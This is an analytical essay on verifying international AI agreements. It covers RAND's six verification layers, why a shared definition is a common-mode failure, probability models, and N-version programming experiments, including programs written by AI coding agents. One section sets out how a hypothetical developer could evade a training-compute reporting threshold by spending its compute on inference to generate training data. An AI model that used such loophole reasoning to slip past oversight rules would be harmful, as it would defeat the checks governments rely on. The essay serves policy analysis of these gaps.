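# How a Shared Definition Can Defeat Every Layer of AI Verification

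## What the layers of AI verification take from one definition

Verification means checking whether a party is following rules it has agreed to. In arms control, it includes inspecting missile sites and accounting for nuclear material. In artificial intelligence, it would cover the training and use of large models. Governments that agree to limit or report such work may fear that a rival will cheat and pull ahead, so researchers have looked for ways to check a foreign data centre without exposing its secrets. Most of their designs start from hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies the proposed mechanisms, notes that proposed agreements rely largely on controlling the hardware behind frontier systems, the most capable of their time. Training such a system takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and a building full of chips is harder to hide than a dataset or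 an algorithm.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design for verification. Chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, and inspectors check a sample of chips to see whether the transcript explains the snapshots. Chip-producing countries track where the chips go. Shavit uses two terms from computer security that later authors kept: the Prover, which must show that it complies, and the Verifier, which checks. The design assumes that the Prover will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant.

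Later plans combine several kinds of check. Drawing on nuclear, chemical and financial oversight, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that a layered arrangement of institutions is the most likely to succeed. The reasoning, known as defence in depth, is that if some protections fail, others will still maintain safety. But every layer relies on the agreement to define what counts as training, which models the rules cover and which sites their owners must register. An activity outside those definitions can pass every check even if all the checks work perfectly. No layered AI verification regime has operated yet, so this argument rests on how the proposed checks would work and on experience in other fields.

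### Six layers and four subgoals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed account of how the checks might fit together. It draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months. It describes six verification layers, each a set of similar mechanisms meant to be able to verify compliance on its own.

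The first layer is on the AI chips. Secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software, which can sign certificates recording which code and data produced a model. The second layer uses network taps, separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips so that analysts can compare it with the work the Prover says it did. The third layer uses analog sensors to measure things like power draw, and the Verifier checks whether the declared work explains the total. Trusted chips also re-run random segments of that work to check whether its results are genuine.

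The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes give employees a protected way to report a violation, perhaps through regular visits to an office that the Verifier controls. Interviews may bring out inconsistencies that employees did not mean to reveal. National intelligence services can use informants, intercepted signals and computer intrusion without the Prover's cooperation. Large projects offer them many possible sources. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and the one on Google's Gemini lists 1,254.

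Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The personnel layers could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team.

Each layer has to establish the same four things, which Baker and colleagues call subgoals. They adapted the scheme from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a state's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. Two subgoals concern the uses of computing power that the Prover has declared, and two concern uses it may have concealed:

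- **1.A:** the Prover really did the work it declared.
- **1.B:** the declared work has the properties that the rules require.
- **2.A:** the declared clusters of chips did no other large-scale work.
- **2.B:** the Prover has no large undeclared clusters.

If all four claims hold, the Prover cannot have used large-scale computing power in breach of the rules. A cheat needs to defeat only one of the claims, so a regime is about as strong as the weakest of them.

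Cryptographic proofs make the evidence for some of these claims harder to forge, but they do not add a seventh layer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data link into and out of a data centre. The taps compute hashes, short fingerprints that commit the Prover to the data without revealing it. The Verifier can later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were misreported, 3,200 random challenges would expose the misreporting with 96 per cent confidence. The design serves subgoals 1.A and 2.A.

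Zero-knowledge proofs go further and show that a computation ran as claimed while keeping its contents secret. In early 2025 Baker and colleagues estimated that they require roughly 500,000 times as much computation as running the original computation alone. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances since then on one type, the zkSNARK, which lets a provider prove that a given model produced a given response. The proof doesn't show whether a rule should have restricted that model.

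Inspectors also work across several layers. They can open a sample of monitoring devices to look for tampering, or trace chips from factory to destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. They could begin all of this immediately if governments granted access. Baker and colleagues also consider human auditors who devise new tests as their findings come in, though this would somewhat reduce the Prover's secrecy.

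### What the agreement fixes for every layer

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do or a rule must cover, and people build implementations or checks from it. Chip firmware and a list of interview questions are both implementations. If firmware fails to record a workload as its specification required, the fault lies in the implementation, and a sensor built by another team may still catch the workload. If the specification omits that kind of workload, every team can do its job correctly and the record will still be missing.

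Engineers call it a coincident failure when two or more versions or layers fail on the same case, whatever the cause. In a common-mode failure, several safeguards fail together from one shared cause. That cause can be physical. For example, network taps and analog sensors may both send their readings to the same trusted computers for analysis, and a fault there could disable two layers at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the question of whether techniques for making AI systems safe fail independently or together. Software engineers encountered the same problem earlier in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs from one specification and compare the outputs to catch errors. A shared definition is a common cause that can affect an unusually wide range of layers, because both the chip firmware and the interviews use it.

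An agreement sets three things for every layer of verification, and drafters can easily confuse them. It defines the conduct it forbids. It sets the trigger, often a numerical threshold, for duties to report, declare or admit inspectors. It also provides the test that each check uses to classify its findings as compliant or non-compliant.

A rule might require reporting every training run above 10^25 FLOP, a figure that also appears in the European Union's AI Act. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, the basic unit of arithmetic in these systems. Baker and colleagues put the peak speed of an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second and report that training commonly achieves around half of a chip's peak. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,000 chips.

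Suppose the agreement defines a model's reportable training compute as the operations that adjust that model's own weights. Developers must count these operations, and the agreement's duties apply to any model whose total passes 10^25 (a "covered model"). Owners must register any cluster with the computing capacity of at least 1,000 H100 chips (1,000 H100-equivalents) as a "declared facility" and open it to verification. They must also confidentially declare all large workloads on these clusters, whether training or not.

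The forbidden act is then to complete a training run above 10^25 FLOP without reporting it. The triggers are the size of the cluster, the size of the workload and the total for the run. The test adds up the operations that count as training and compares the result with 10^25. These elements can differ in breadth. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds within each subgoal at half the level of the overall rule, so that two small violations cannot add up to a large one unnoticed, and say that backup evaluations could use different test data. Both measures add some safety, but a lower threshold still leaves out any operations that the definition of "training" excludes, and an evaluation with new data still tests for the same rule.

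### Three ways to evade one rule

Three hypothetical developers each have a project that needs 1.4 × 10^25 operations, and none is willing to report it. The first does a single training run of that size and declares only 8 × 10^24 operations. The second does the same, but also exploits a fault in its chips' secure boot so that they issue no certificates for the undeclared 6 × 10^24 operations.

The third developer trains its model with 8 × 10^24 operations and declares exactly that. It spends the other 6 × 10^24 running an older model to write the new model's training texts. Running a finished model is inference, which the definition above does not count. The developer declares this job truthfully too. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists four techniques that might escape thresholds on training compute. One is the reuse of existing models, including distillation,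 in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs. Baker and colleagues observe that generating synthetic data may account for a growing share of training. If the new model is as capable as those the drafters had in mind, the rule has a definitional gap, or loophole, because its wording leaves out an activity they meant to cover.

The table assumes that every layer works as its designers hope, apart from the one faulty device.

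| Layer | Developer that lies in its declaration | Developer that exploits a fault in secure boot | Developer that acts outside the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Certificates show more training than declared | No alarm: the faulty chips omit the certificates | Certificates show one training run below the threshold and one inference job, both as declared |
| Network taps | Sampled traffic does not fit the declared work | Sampled traffic still reveals extra training | Sampled traffic fits both declared jobs |
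| Analog sensors | Power use exceeds what the declared work needs | Power use still exceeds what the declared work needs | The two jobs account for the power used |
| Whistleblowers | Engineers can report the false total | Engineers can report the false total or the exploit | Staff know why the inference job ran, but the declarations they check are true |
| Interviews | Answers may contradict the declaration | Answers may contradict the declaration or expose the exploit | Honest answers agree with the declaration |
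| National intelligence | Agents may obtain the true total | Agents may obtain the true total or learn of the exploit | Agents may learn the whole plan, which breaks no rule |

Layering works as its advocates promise against the first two developers. The lie conceals more than two-fifths of the run, which sensors should notice on a cluster that does little else. The broken chips disable one layer, but there is still evidence for five others to detect.

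The third developer satisfies all four subgoals honestly. It did the work it declared (1.A). The training total is below 10^25, so the work has the required property (1.B). Its clusters did no other large-scale work (2.A), and it has no hidden clusters (2.B). More accurate sensors would only confirm the declaration more precisely.

An alert auditor might still question a huge inference job that served no customers. Baker and colleagues propose such sanity checks, giving the example of an AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars of computing on weather simulations. But the third developer can truthfully answer that it was producing training data, which the agreement does not count.

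The personnel layers may fail too, although an engineer, unlike a sensor, could know that management divided the project to stay under the threshold. The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues describe are narrow, to protect trade secrets. The two sides agree in advance on the bounds of protected disclosure, including descriptions of potential violations. Interviews would keep to a similar scope. An engineer who reports the data-generation job may therefore fall outside the agreed bounds, and could find that neither the protection nor the reward applies.

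Intelligence services work under no such agreed limits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges that they and whistleblowers would probably be the most effective means of detecting covert projects. The third developer's project is not covert in the relevant sense, because its declarations are complete. A foreign government might obtain the internal memo explaining the whole scheme and still have no rule to apply to it. Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to doubtful evidence, from requests for clarification to focused investigations to partial penalties. Here the evidence is clear, but the conduct is permitted. The government can complain, or raise the matter in a standing consultative commission like those used under arms control treaties, but it would be asking for a change to the agreement. It would have a better case if the agreement included a purpose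 clause, which covers conduct by its aim or effect rather than by a list or number.

### Independent layers, one rule

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". They also describe writing good rules as a critical open challenge, but leave it outside their scope. These positions are compatible because the independence they describe concerns how the checks can fail. A flaw in a chip's firmware doesn't make a power meter more likely to misread, and neither fault makes an engineer more likely to keep quiet. "Largely" allows for some overlap, such as shared computers for analysis. This analysis takes the rule as given. Even robust proof that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, they write, leaves open whether that limit addresses the danger that worried the policymakers.

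Let D be the set of acts that the definition's wording covers, and I the set that its drafters meant to cover. Each of the six layers gathers evidence on whether an act in D took place. If the layers err independently, their agreement is strong evidence about D, but it is no evidence about acts that are in I but not in D. The six layers can therefore provide confidence only that the Prover complied with the definition as written.

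Dividing the work this way is practical because identifying which models, data and code a developer used is much the same task whatever the rule turns out to be, so engineers can build the equipment before diplomats settle the wording. Other researchers divide the work similarly. Cankaya and colleagues do not address which workloads to allow, and Shavit leaves principled methods for choosing thresholds to future research. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on training compute as a proxy for risk because they think AI safety is too poorly understood to support a more ambitious standard. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) do address the earlier step in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, where they examine how governance goals can become concrete claims that someone can check.

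Hashed logs and signed certificates describe what a cluster did, whether or not a rule forbade it at the time, so they can partly make up for a definition that left something out. If the parties later decided to count the generation of training data, a Verifier could apply the new definition to old records, provided the agreement had obliged the Prover to keep them. That would help with the third developer, whose clusters all carried monitoring equipment, but not with one that had spread the same work over sites of 900 H100-equivalents each. Those sites would fall below the registration threshold, so no tap or sensor would have recorded anything.

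## What probability theory says about layers that share a definition

The usual argument for adding layers of verification is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose that each of six layers misses 30 per cent of violations (an illustrative figure, since nobody has measured one) and that the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely. The probability that all six miss a violation is then 0.3^6, or about 0.07 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this product as the claim behind defence in depth, and adds that it needs correcting wherever independence fails. An example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which also assumes independence, gives a failure probability of one in ten billion.

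Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs do not necessarily fail independently even if separate teams write them without communicating. Early advocates of N-version programming had presumed that such programs would fail independently, and hoped to multiply their failure probabilities in the same way.

### Why separately written programs fail together

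Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs a population of programmers might produce. For any input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of that population whose programs fail on x. This is also the chance that a newly written program fails on x, so it measures how difficult the input is.

Take one particular case. If two teams work in isolation, both their versions fail on it with probability θ(x)², and n versions all fail with probability θ(x)^n. Nobody knows which case will come up next, so the overall probability is an average across cases, weighted by how often each occurs:

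P(all n fail) = average of θ(x)^n

The simple multiplication does these steps in the wrong order. It averages θ first and then raises the result to the power n. For two versions, the error is exactly the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs between cases:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They compared the versions to two coins that each have a 40 per cent chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60 per cent chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails together 26 per cent of the time, instead of the 25 per cent expected if they were independent, even though neither coin affects the other.

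The difference can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five cases and four possible programs. All the programs handle the most common case correctly, and it makes up 99 per cent of use. On the other four cases, θ ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58 per cent of the time. Two randomly chosen programs both fail 0.37 per cent of the time, about 110 times the rate that independence would give. When the first program fails, the second also fails 64 per cent of the time, because the first failure suggests that the case is hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that experiments have found similar clustering of failures in real programs, including AI-written ones.

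Eckhardt and Lee studied systems that take a majority vote, but in a verification regime one alarm from any layer should be enough to start an investigation, so the regime fails only if every layer misses. As n grows, the chance that all n layers miss a given case, θ^n, shrinks towards zero if θ is below 1 but stays at 1 if θ equals 1. The joint miss rate therefore falls towards, but never below, the share of cases that every layer is certain to miss.

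Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, for example with different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, and for two methods A and B:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If B is always right on the cases where A can fail, the two never fail together, however often each fails alone. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

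Verification layers seem well placed to benefit from this effect. A power meter and an interview work so differently that the violations hardest for one to detect may be easy for the other. But that advantage applies only to acts that both test for.

### A gap common to every layer

Let g be the share of violations that fall in a definitional gap, where "violation" means any act that the drafters meant to forbid. For these acts θ = 1 in every layer, because a layer that works perfectly will still classify the act as compliant. Outside the gap, let each layer miss with probability m, independently of the others. Then:

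P = g + (1 − g)m^n

With g at 5 per cent and m at 30 per cent, six layers miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000729, or 5.07 per cent of violations. Twelve such layers miss 5.00 per cent, as do six layers that each miss only 10 per cent outside the gap. Halving the gap while keeping the original six layers lowers the figure to 2.57 per cent.

Testing the layers one at a time would give little warning of this. Each layer misses the whole gap and 30 per cent of everything else, or 33.5 per cent in all, which looks only slightly worse than before. Multiplying six such rates together would give a predicted joint miss rate of 0.14 per cent, but the true rate is about 36 times higher.

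### Splitting the layers between two definitions

Suppose three layers apply one definition and three apply another. Each definition has a gap of 5 per cent, and 1 per cent of violations fall in both gaps. A finding under either definition counts as a violation.

| Where the violation falls | Share of violations | Chance that all six layers miss it | Contribution to the joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
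| In both gaps | 1% | 1 | 1.000% |
| Only in the first definition's gap | 4% | 0.3^3 = 0.027 | 0.108% |
| Only in the second definition's gap | 4% | 0.3^3 = 0.027 | 0.108% |
| In neither gap | 91% | 0.3^6 = 0.000729 | 0.066% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.28% |

Adding the second definition cuts the miss rate by about three-quarters, which six extra layers under the first definition could not do. Most of the remaining misses come from the overlap between the two definitions' gaps. The joint miss rate would fall to 0.34 per cent if the gaps did not overlap at all, and return to 5.07 per cent if they coincided.

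An even split works best here. Dividing the layers four to two gives 1.46 per cent, and five to one gives 2.28 per cent. Littlewood and Miller proved a general result of this kind for systems in which one working version is enough. For example, with five versions and three equally good methods, using the methods two, two and one times is better than using them three, one and one times.

Better still, all six layers could apply both definitions, which would lower the miss rate to 1.07 per cent. The improvement comes from having a second definition, and splitting the layers is only one way to use it. It also depends on counting an act as a violation if it meets either definition. If an act had to meet both, the effective gap would grow to 9 per cent, the share of violations that at least one definition leaves out. However, under the either-definition rule, the second definition may cover harmless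 conduct that the first rightly excluded.

### When the violator chooses the case

All these figures are calculated as if violations arrived at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the two-method equation to intrusion detectors, programs that watch computer systems for attacks. In their version, θ_A(x) is the chance that detector A misses attack x. They point out that attackers control the mix of attacks, so a detector's average performance may be a poor predictor of how it handles the next attack.

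A Prover has even more control, because it can read the definition and may have helped to negotiate it. If it knows of a gap and can fit its project inside, the probability that every layer misses the project is 1, whether g is 5 per cent or 0.005 per cent. The relevant quantity is then the maximum of the joint miss probability across cases rather than the average.

Using two definitions doesn't change this if their gaps overlap, because the Prover can choose an act in the overlap. Shrinking the overlap from 1 per cent of violations to 0.1 per cent gives no protection against a Prover that knows where it is. Eliminating the overlap does give protection, because the Prover's best option would then be an act in only one of the gaps. Three layers would still apply a definition that covers that act, and the Prover's chance of escaping all three would be 2.7 per cent.

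The size of the gap still matters for violators that do not know about it or cannot use it. If a fifth of violators can exploit a 5 per cent gap and the rest act as before, six layers under one definition miss about 24 per cent of violations. A small gap may also take longer to find, or be too narrow for a developer's intended project. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) measures security by the effort an adversary needs. It models three redundant encrypted channels between a motor and its controller. Giving each channel a different key can substantially increase the work of guessing the keys, but it cannot make up for a serious weakness in the encryption scheme that the channels share. Similarly, using different sensors cannot make up for a serious gap in the definition they all apply.

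Baker and colleagues also assume that a Prover will choose to violate the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught, so they treat a regime as only as strong as its weakest subgoal. If the chances of detecting a violation of the four subgoals are 99, 95, 90 and 60 per cent, the regime's overall chance of detection is 60 per cent. Baker and colleagues allow for two exceptions: the easiest subgoal to evade may be too expensive to exploit, and a Prover might combine small violations of several subgoals.

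Layers and subgoals therefore combine differently, because another layer gives the Verifier one more chance to catch the same violation, while each subgoal is another place where the Prover can cheat. But the weakest-subgoal rule assumes that any violation makes at least one of the four claims false. A Prover that exploits a definitional gap leaves all four true, so the gap is in effect a fifth route with a detection probability of zero. The 60 per cent figure in this example would be too optimistic for any Prover that could use the gap.

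### Influences shared by builders and drafters

The gap formula assumes that layers fail independently outside the gap. Eckhardt and Lee made a similar assumption when they supposed that teams work in perfect isolation. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, dropped it. They add common influences, meaning anything unpredictable that affects the development of both versions, such as a change to the specification, a moved deadline or a shared set of tests. Even for a single case x, the joint failure probability then has an extra term:

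θ_AB(x) = θ_A(x)θ_B(x) + covariance due to the common influences

Suppose that a fault in the computers shared by the network taps and analog sensors disables both layers 10 per cent of the time, on top of their ordinary misses. Outside the gap, the chance that all six layers miss a violation roughly doubles, from 0.07 to 0.15 per cent, but the overall miss rate rises only from 5.07 to 5.14 per cent. If the layers' misses outside the gap coincided completely, the overall rate would be 33.5 per cent. If the layers complemented one another perfectly, it would fall only to 5 per cent. Assuming independence can therefore greatly change the second term of the gap formula, but it does not affect the first.

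The model also applies to drafting the definition. Before the text is final, nobody knows which activities it will leave out, so the wording is a common influence on every layer. Salako and Strigini prove that if two development processes are otherwise statistically identical, replacing a common influence with two independent ones, each with the same probabilities as the original, never increases the expected rate of joint failure. Here, that would mean having two teams draft definitions separately.

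How much this helps depends on whether the teams overlook the same things, which is Eckhardt and Lee's problem with drafters in place of programmers. If each team had a 5 per cent chance of omitting each activity, the expected overlap would be 0.05², or 0.25 per cent of violations. Suppose instead that a quarter of violations are of kinds that each team omits 20 per cent of the time, and that neither team omits the rest. Each team still omits 5 per cent of violations on average, but the expected overlap is 0.25 × 0.2², or 1 per cent, as in the table. Two teams working in isolation can still omit the same activities because those activities are hard to define.

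The condition that the probabilities stay the same is hard to meet. If negotiators had to divide their time between two texts, both might be worse. If two hurried definitions each had a gap of 15 per cent, with an overlap of 6 per cent, splitting them across six layers would give a joint miss rate of 6.5 per cent, which is worse than with one careful definition. Communication between teams can also help, since correcting an error in a shared specification removes a likely cause of faults from every version at once. Boeing decided against diverse software in its 777 airliner partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

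### Two unknown quantities

These models show how g affects a regime, but not how to find its value. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about θ. Estimating it for a single case would require running many independently written programs on that case, and real projects do not produce them. For intrusion detectors, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring performance separately for each category of attack. A Verifier could similarly stage violations to learn how often each layer misses each kind. But the testers would have to think of the categories first. If they thought of one that the definition left out, the parties could amend the text, and g would then consist of whatever nobody had yet thought of. The models also describe averages over many possible definitions, whereas an agreement has only one, whose gap may be much larger or smaller than the average.

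The other unknown is whether the definition binds all six layers. The formula assumes that it does, which is reasonable for chips, taps and sensors that classify workloads by a written test. Whistleblowers, interviewers and intelligence officers can recognise an evasion that no written test describes. Suppose that s of the n layers can catch acts in the gap as well as they catch any others. Then:

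P = g × m^s + (1 − g)m^n

If national intelligence is the only layer that doesn't use the shared definition (s = 1), the joint miss rate falls from 5.07 to 1.57 per cent. If none of the three personnel layers uses it (s = 3), the rate falls to 0.20 per cent. The effect is larger for a Prover that deliberately acts in the gap. Its chance of escaping notice falls from 100 per cent to 30 per cent when s = 1 and to 2.7 per cent when s = 3.

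Whether a layer belongs in s depends on what the parties do with its findings. Whistleblowers and interviews count only if the parties have agreed that people may disclose more than violations as the text defines them. Intelligence counts only if the government that receives it is willing to act on conduct the agreement permits, for example by threatening to withdraw.

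## Experiments with programs written from one specification

Nobody can measure the gap in an agreement that does not exist yet, but software researchers have measured something similar. They asked separate teams to write the same program from one specification, then counted the faults that came from the specification. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, lists nine such experiments on N-version programming, published between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. In most of them, the teams worked without talking to each other, and their programs had to pass an acceptance test. The researchers then ran the programs on many more inputs and compared the outputs with each other or with those of a "golden" program, a reference version that they had tested heavily and trusted.

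A fault is a flaw in a program's text, and a failure is a wrong output. Some faults arise because the specification is ambiguous, incomplete or wrong. Others are mistakes by programmers who had adequate instructions. Only specification faults resemble a definitional gap. In the best-known of these experiments, the researchers did not blame the specification for any of the faults that their programs shared.

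### Faults that came from the specification

At KFK, a nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, three teams each wrote a program to shut down a reactor, using different programming languages. Bishop reports 104 faults, of which only 12 came from the specification. After acceptance testing 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. If the 18 were all among the original 104, testing had removed 84 of the 92 programming faults but only 2 of the 12 specification faults. The specification left some things out and described others ambiguously, so the programmers had to make their own choices and could easily make the same ones. In ten cases the same fault appeared in two of the three programs.

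The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) gave a similar task to teams in England, Norway and Finland. Bishop, Esp and colleagues (*PODS*, 1986) wanted to imitate a normal industrial process, so the teams developed and tested their programs carefully before anyone compared them. The comparison revealed seven faults, all caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five affected one program each, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and the other two affected two programs each. The project used two specification methods and two programming languages, but it introduced this variety after the shared requirements were written, too late to prevent the faults.

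In a follow-up, the researchers put faults back into the PODS programs and switched them on two at a time. Most of the pairs that failed together much more often than expected by chance came from known problems in the requirements. Some pairs never failed together, because one program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0. These pairs are a real example of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

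In 1983, John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) varied the specification itself. Their 18 programs came from three specifications of the same problem, one in English, one in a formal language called OBJ and one in a program design language. They still found 21 related faults. Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that one person wrote all three specifications, so their "independence was syntactic only". If that person had forgotten a case or misunderstood the problem, the error would probably have appeared in all three. The experiment could therefore show whether a more precise notation prevents misreadings, but not whether separate authors would have left different gaps. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if a single committee drafted both its English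 and Chinese texts.

NASA then sponsored an experiment with twenty programs. It employed sixty programmers from four universities, according to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The programs had to read signals from an aircraft's motion sensors, identify any sensors that had failed and estimate the aircraft's acceleration from the rest. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) describes three rounds of testing. The two-person teams that wrote the programs first had to pass 75 test cases. Twenty new programmers then corrected the programs against about 1,200 "certification" cases. Finally, the researchers ran the programs on more than 900,000 simulated flight inputs.

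Some of the shared faults clearly came from the wording. Nine programs followed one of two wrong readings of the rule for deciding when a sensor had failed. Fifteen didn't calculate certain values for sensors that had failed beforehand, which Vouk and McAllister trace partly to unclear wording and partly to the programmers' unfamiliarity with the subject. Other faults had nothing to do with the specification. Eleven programs did not properly cut sensor inputs to 12 bits, although the instruction was explicit. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, another report on the project, counts 61 distinct faults, seven of them shared. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

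Testing had the opposite effect here from the one at KFK. The certification round removed every known specification fault, but subtler programming faults survived, some of them in as many as five programs. The teams had asked an average of 150 questions each during development, and the NASA researchers added the answers and corrections to the specification before certification began. The new programmers therefore worked from a text whose known ambiguities had already been resolved, which probably explains the difference.

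### Knight and Leveson's result and the dispute over it

John Knight and Nancy Leveson designed their 1986 experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a hypothetical anti-missile system. Each program read radar data, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted to the experiment. Every program got a different set of tests, so that a common set would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, called the golden program.

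The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99 per cent of inputs. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, and eight failed together twice. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reworks the data, gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned at one university would not fully explain them.

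Knight and Leveson's experiment is probably the most famous evidence that separately written programs fail together, but they did not think the specification was to blame. They had rewritten it to remove ambiguities found in an earlier project that used the same problem. They attributed the shared faults to gaps in the students' knowledge. Some students, for example, checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The result therefore supports the case about shared definitions only indirectly. It bears out Eckhardt and Lee's theoretical argument.

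*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later found equivalent logical errors in different programs, but also apparently unrelated errors that still caused failures on the same inputs. Bishop describes one way this can happen. If a program combines several conditions with OR, an error in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. Two programs with unrelated errors therefore tend to fail on the same inputs. The anti-missile problem contains many such combinations, so Bishop thinks it could be close to a worst case for this effect.

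Avizienis, who proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen in the 1970s, objected that the experiment had not tested his method. He and his former students criticised the casual development process, the classroom programmers, the short acceptance test and the small task, which had a six-page specification. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

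Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were better than the UCLA programs whose failure rates had been published. Theirs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average. Kelly's 18 programs had failed on 27 per cent, and groups of three on 20 per cent, although those inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty. Knight and Leveson also noted that UCLA's later work had never tested statistically whether programs failed independently. A group that included Kelly ran that test on the NASA programs and also rejected independence, which makes the reply convincing on that narrow question.

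Avizienis had a stronger case on specification faults. In UCLA's next experiment, six teams wrote an aircraft landing program in six languages. Whenever someone found a problem in the specification, a coordinator sent a correction to every team. Bishop counts only two shared specification faults among the 93 faults, one from illegible text and one from a team's failure to act on a correction. The University of Iowa and the company Rockwell repeated the exercise with 15 teams and a tighter procedure. The teams asked only 11 questions each, and no specification faults turned up after acceptance testing.

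Knight and Leveson explained UCLA's low count differently. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and intermediate results, so in their view the six programs had practically the same design. Programmers are less likely to misread such detailed instructions, but they are also less likely to avoid an error in them. A wrong algorithm in the specification would have gone into all six programs.

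### AI-written programs

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 language models between them, and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

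Dividing the programs by language made the excess of coincident failures larger. The Pascal, Python and Rust programs each had 419 coincident failures. For Pascal, fewer than three would be expected if failures were independent. Shape of Code recalculated these figures and got slightly different counts but reached the same conclusion. Programs written in different languages by different vendors' tools often failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the possible reasons.

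Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and combined each group's outputs by voting. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. The worst groups failed 419 times, which suggests that programs with the same family of mistakes outvoted the correct answer.

Most of these mistakes were in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions require a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the AI-written programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points form a long, flat triangle. The specification did not ask for that circle, so this is a shared programming mistake. Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity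 in two other conditions, where the specification did not say which of two angles to compare with a threshold. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the answer in borderline cases because the programs had to round their comparisons.

In their introduction, Ron and colleagues say that most of the errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification. Their own fault analysis doesn't support this, since it attributes most of the failures to the circle mistake and most of the remaining faults to wrong formulas and missing checks. Still, whether to blame the specification or the programmer can be a matter of judgement. Four of the students in 1986 compared angles by a method that works in exact arithmetic but fails after rounding. Knight and Leveson blamed the students' weak grasp of numerical analysis, whereas Ron and colleagues blamed the specification's wording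 for a very similar fault.

### Ambiguity makes versions disagree, and agreed errors do not

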